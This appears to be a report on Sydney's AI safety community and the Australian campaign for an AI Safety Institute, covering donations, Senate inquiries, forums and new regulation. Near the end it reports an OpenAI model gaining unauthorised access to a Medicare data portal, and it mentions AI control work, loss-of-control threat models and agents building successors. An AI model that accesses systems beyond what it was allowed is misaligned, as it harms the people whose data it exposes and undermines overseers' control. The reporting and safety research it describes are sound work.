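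The Space's other results are more modest. Elliott ran the Sydney edition of a hackathon on AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. The office also hosted researchers visiting for the AI Safety Forum and helped found an international network of hubs that includes Singapore, Cape Town and Toronto. Lyptus is the only new organisation on the list. Counting individual projects and career changes might bring the total close to the Hub's target of five, but there is little evidence that those projects and changes depended on the office.

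### Keeping people in Sydney

The first risk the Space's organisers name is that members will leave, mainly for San Francisco, until too few skilled people remain to make the office worth visiting. They consider this less likely than a year earlier because membership has grown. However, an average of eight desks are in use, so losing one research team would be noticeable.

Donors may mind it less when people move overseas than those trying to build a community in Sydney, for whom each departure is a loss. Kidd listed Australians' relatively easy access to American and British work visas as a point in the Hub's favour, because graduates could move to where most of the jobs are. By that standard, someone who spends six months in Chippendale and then joins a laboratory in California is a success.

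Lyptus wants to give such people a reason to stay. Its founders argue that safety organisations in San Francisco and London struggle to find talent, while Australia has talented people and too few institutions to employ them. That shortage is hard to fix. Lyptus itself ran out of money almost as soon as it published a well-received study. Toronto's office, Trajectory Labs, started from a stronger position, opening in January 2025 with space for about 30 people and funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker.

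Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also opened a Sydney office, but it may not keep many safety researchers in the country. Capital Brief's *AI lab Anthropic launches Sydney office* listed planned jobs in sales, finance, marketing, policy and applied AI, with research and technical engineering roles only a long-term hope.

The Space's organisers also worry that growing too fast would make conversations shallower and drive experienced people away. Most members are technical and expect AI to match or surpass humans. The organisers want to admit newcomers at a rate the group can absorb. That is reasonable for a small office, but if they choose people who already share the group's expectations about AI, they will hear fewer good objections to those expectations.

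### Donations and independence

The Space received US$10,000 around June 2026 from Brayden McLean, who works at Anthropic and took part in a question-and-answer event at the office. The gift is nearly a fifth of the US$53,167 in grants that the Hub and Space have disclosed. The Space lists it under McLean's name, not Anthropic's, and mentions no conditions.

Gifts like this now attract more attention because of a wider argument about effective altruism and AI companies. The movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them joined AI companies and became rich. Their donations can now support groups that are supposed to scrutinise those companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes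 almost the opposite complaint, that organisations tied to the movement are part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded to the movement's critics in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), ten days before Williams's article appeared. Robinson said that people sometimes misread the movement because its ideas are strange, that it should explain them better, and that although AI safety gets the most emphasis, global health and development has received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can said it was good that the movement had no leader. These are fair answers to the charge that effective altruism is a single-minded AI lobby, but they don't address whether a group can stay independent of a company whose staff help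 fund it.

That question matters in Chippendale because some people there test AI companies' products. Lyptus's study included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the government institute whose staff use the office examines new models. There is no sign that McLean's gift, which came after Lyptus had published, affected any of this work. The Space has also named its main donors, so outsiders can check for themselves. If company employees came to pay most of the rent, the office would find it harder to reassure people that its members could criticise those companies freely.

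## Sydney voices in the campaign for an AI Safety Institute

Throughout 2024 and most of 2025, a national campaign called Australians for AI Safety asked the federal government to create the AI Safety Institute, whose staff now use the Chippendale office. The charity Good Ancestors coordinates the campaign, and its chief executive, Greg Sadler, is the campaign's spokesperson. Only a few of the people who publicly argued for an institute had clear ties to Sydney.

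### The 2023 letter

In mid-2023 the federal government published a discussion paper, "Safe and Responsible AI", and invited comments until 26 July. Shortly before the deadline, the campaign launched with an open letter to Ed Husic, the minister responsible. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) lists the signatories' four requests, which did not yet include an institute. They wanted Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, to address them alongside better-known risks despite the uncertainty, to work with other countries on governance, and to support safety research.

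Good Ancestors also held workshops on how to write their own submissions for members of the public. About 50 people had attended when the letter came out. In a survey, roughly three-quarters said they expected to make a submission, and about 70% said they probably would not have done so without the workshop. Organisers later counted more than 70 community submissions. The workshops probably raised that number, although the survey answers were predictions, and people gave them to the hosts who had just helped them. Nobody has published how many submissions came from Sydney. AIS ANZ worked on campaigns with Good Ancestors in this period, so some of its Sydney members may well have taken part.

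### The Senate inquiry

In May 2024 Australia joined the Seoul Declaration, an international agreement on AI safety. In an August press release, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, Australians for AI Safety described the declaration as a commitment to "create or expand" AI safety institutes and complained that Husic had not explained how Australia would respond.

The Senate had already set up an inquiry into AI adoption that March. Its chair, Tony Sheldon of Labor, and deputy chair, David Shoebridge of the Greens, were both from New South Wales, according to the committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). More than 40 Australian AI experts sent the inquiry a joint submission through the campaign. They argued that Australia needed an institute to contribute to global work on systems that might match or surpass human abilities,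 and that the country should not wait for something to go wrong before acting.

In its own submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the charity Good Ancestors said the proposed institute should evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research into their safety, and work with similar bodies overseas. It also wanted import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which could make it harder to obtain the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. When Sadler gave evidence on 16 August, he recommended an institute modelled on Britain's. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to promote adoption, which Sadler thought competed with safety.

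Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, testified alongside Sadler. Harmony tests advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. It had staff in Australia and the United States, and was one of the Hub's neighbours at the University of Sydney. Pour warned that the next generation of models could pose grave risks to public safety, and argued that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". Harmony worked with governments as well as AI companies, so it might have won business from such an institute. Pour may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

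Hunter Jay, now a director of the shared office, wrote separately and in much stronger terms. Jay told the committee in *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk* that AI could kill everyone on Earth before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. Jay thought the danger would come from later systems that were better than people at nearly every task and could copy and improve themselves, not from existing ones.

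Jay wanted an institute that would only develop ways to align powerful models with human interests, assess models and alignment methods from elsewhere, and work internationally to stop the release of models that failed. The last task went well beyond the partnerships Good Ancestors had in mind. Other governments would have to accept common tests and enforce them against their own companies, which no Australian institute could arrange alone. Jay was working in Europe at the time, so the submission can be linked to Sydney only in hindsight.

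Gradient Institute, the research organisation that shared a building with Harmony, had the longest documented appearance of any Sydney group. Its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, gave evidence for 45 minutes in May 2024, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). The announcement doesn't summarise his evidence, so it doesn't show whether he supported an AI Safety Institute. Among these witnesses, Pour is the only one with a Sydney connection who clearly asked for such an institute.

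### The committee's answer and the case against

None of the committee's 13 recommendations in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) called for an AI safety institute. The first called for a new law covering high-risk uses of AI across the economy, and the third would have explicitly applied that law to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Most of the rest concerned workers' rights, copyright, automated government decisions and data centres.

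The campaign may have persuaded one member. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, cited Sadler's evidence when recommending that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. Pocock is an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory.

The Coalition members, then in opposition, objected mainly to the proposed law. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds argued that an AI Act would reduce productivity when growth was already weak, and that Parliament should use one only to fill gaps it could not close by amending existing laws. They cited forecasts that AI could add 200,000 jobs and up to $115 billion a year to the economy. But they also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" and took threats to cybersecurity and national security seriously. Their argument applies much less to an institute that tests models and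 gives advice, because it would impose few costs on ordinary businesses.

Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the University of Adelaide's machine learning institute, told the committee in July 2024 that Australia had been slow to adopt AI and benefit from it because it focused on risk instead of opportunity. *'AI is the technology of our time'* (University of Adelaide, 2024) reports the evidence, including a call for Australia to build its own large language model. He thought a country that did not take an active part in AI would have almost no say in what happened to it.

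This is a reasonable worry about where money and attention go. However, van den Hengel praised Canada, Singapore and South Korea for investing far more than Australia, and all three were also setting up safety institutes, so a country can do both. Van den Hengel also cited Australia's rank of 93rd out of 133 countries for economic complexity, but that is weak evidence that caution about AI has held the country back, because an economy that exports a lot of minerals would score badly anyway.

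### The AI Safety Forums

The first Australian AI Safety Forum took place at the Sydney Knowledge Hub on 7 and 8 November 2024, the same month the committee reported. Almost 100 people attended, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* (2024). Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the federal industry department, opened the forum, and Pour was among the speakers. The organisers included Sadler, University of Sydney law professor Kimberlee Weatherall and Gradient co-founder Tiberio Caetano. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024) lists Open Philanthropy and several parts of the university among the funders.

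Campaigners could therefore meet officials without a parliamentary hearing. The two groups had a closer relationship by the second forum, on 7 and 8 July 2026. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026) acknowledges the industry department's sponsorship of the event, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, used the forum to describe the new institute's work.

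Researchers from the Chippendale office also presented at the forum. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026), a software engineer's account, describes two presentations by Lyptus Research. In one experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent a budget and told it to create a successor with "improved character", then gave each successor the same task. After several rounds, traits such as warmth and assertiveness seemed to settle at sensible levels.

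The other presentation updated the group's study of hacking. GPT-5.5 solved 80.7% of the tasks with a limit of two million tokens, and 92.4% when the researchers let it retry the ones it had failed with up to 50 million. Joel Becker had guessed that the newest models could solve nearly all the tasks, and these results suggest he was about right.

PauseAI, an international movement campaigning to halt frontier AI development, left less evidence of what it did at the forum. Its Australian chapter has ten core volunteers and an organiser in Sydney. A later funding application mentioned the forum's sessions on how middle powers might influence the United States and China (PauseAI Australia, 2026), so somebody from the group may have attended. There is no public record of PauseAI giving a talk, running a stall or protesting there. The chapter's activity log (PauseAI Australia, 2026) stops in April.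 Most of the local events it lists were in Canberra or Melbourne, and Sydney does not appear in any entry.

### From election promise to working institute

Before the 2025 federal election, Australians for AI Safety published another open letter. Signatories asked the next government for an AI Safety Institute and an AI Act with mandatory rules for high-risk systems. The campaign also published a scorecard of candidates' positions and helped voters email those who had not replied. Pour and Yanni Kyriacos of AIS ANZ signed the letter and provided statements of support. Kyriacos argued that Australians were understandably hesitant to use AI while serious safety concerns remained.

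Labor won the election and announced the institute that November, granting the first request. It turned down the second, and under the National AI Plan, which followed in December, the government would rely mainly on existing laws.

The institute was due to open in early 2026, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*. It seems to have started a few months late, because the department was still holding information sessions about setting it up in April. By July it was operating, led by Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton told the Sydney audience that the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners and had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts.

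Two of the institute's first projects were with Australian researchers. One, with Gradient, concerns the risks that can arise when many AI agents interact, even if each follows its own rules. The other, led by CSIRO, the national science agency, concerns how people can oversee capable AI systems and check that they do what was intended. The institute had also hired Paul Salmon, a safety scientist who had supported the 2025 letter, as a research lead. This means that one of the people who asked for the institute now helps run its research, though his expertise is enough to explain why he was hired.

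Funding is the most obvious limit on what the institute can do. The Australian Government (2026) gave it $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year. In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) put Canada's funding at about $50 million over five years and Singapore's at about $11 million a year, in Australian dollars. Britain had allocated around $460 million. Weatherall reported strong support at the forum for a much larger Australian budget.

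The government did not formally reply to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026, more than a year after the final report. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay welcomed the institute but said it was too small and too slow to start. Jay's main objection was that the government had ignored the two main dangers: people misusing capable models to make pathogens or attack infrastructure, and AI systems escaping human control, possibly within two to five years.

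Jay was only partly right about misuse. The government's long reply briefly covered AI-enabled crime and mentioned that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group on synthetic biology and AI, but did not say what the group would do. The complaint about loss of control was fairer. The government promised to test frontier models for safety, but did not discuss what would happen if people could no longer control them.

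Three months later, Charlton made human control the theme of the forum speech and named misalignment as the most important frontier risk. The speech addressed much of Jay's complaint about what the government would discuss, though the budget stayed the same. There is no evidence that Jay's letter prompted the change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had raised cyber and biological risks with the government in Canberra on the day of the April reply, and a minister is more likely to remember that meeting than a letter.

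### How much the campaign mattered

PauseAI Australia has claimed some of the credit for the institute. In its funding application, the group wrote that it had advocated for one for over a year, and that catastrophic and existential risk was now one of the institute's three stated aims. Existential risk was not one of the three goals Charlton listed, though work on it could fit under any of them. The group also dates its founding to 2025, so part of its year of advocacy came after the government announced the institute.

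The government had reasons to act besides the campaign. By August 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all moved to create institutes. Microsoft's Lee Hickin told the Senate inquiry that Australia would benefit from joining them. When the government announced the Australian institute, the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a Sydney university centre, said the announcement confirmed Australia's 2024 commitment to join an international network of such bodies. Academics signed the campaign's letters, so university support was not entirely separate from it, but Microsoft and the allied governments had their own reasons.

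With that commitment and those allies, Australia would probably have created some kind of institute eventually. But eighteen months passed between Seoul and the announcement, and by the 2025 election campaigners were pointing out that Australia was the only signatory that had not met the commitment. Repeated reminders may have kept the idea under consideration or led the government to act sooner. The appointment of a new industry minister, Tim Ayres, after the election is a simpler explanation that also fits the timing. The clearest official trace of the campaign is Pocock's recommendation. The government listed it among those it was answering when it described the institute in 2026, but by then it had already decided to create the institute.

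The request for binding rules is a better test of the campaign's strength, because allied governments and business were less clearly pushing for them. The same letter's request for an AI Act failed. A PauseAI petition for compulsory independent safety evaluations got only 168 signatures in September 2025, and the minister replied by pointing to voluntary measures.

The government changed its position after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal in June 2026. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies, though it still needs legislation. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents. White's *Australia rolls out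 new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* added that they would have to assess risks. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presented the regulator as a response to the breach. Campaigners had already proposed similar ideas to ministers, which may have made them easier to adopt, but the breach seems to have mattered far more.

### The new parliamentary committee

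Parliament has since opened another inquiry, through a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence with 13 questions to answer. Sydney's best-known witness so far is probably Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW, who appeared on 21 October 2026. Walsh had written in The Guardian that the committee should have asked American AI executives harder questions when they appeared before it. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reported that the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied harder questions.

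Before public submissions closed in September, the Sydney AI Safety Space held its watch party, where people who wanted to understand the inquiry and perhaps contribute could watch the AIS ANZ panel and start writing a submission with others. The panel included Sadler and a colleague from Good Ancestors, along with speakers from Gradient, the Uniting Church and Global Shield, which works on catastrophic risk. The evening had much the same purpose as the 2023 workshops, but this time the organisers have not published a survey, so it is unclear how many attendees went on to write to the committee.
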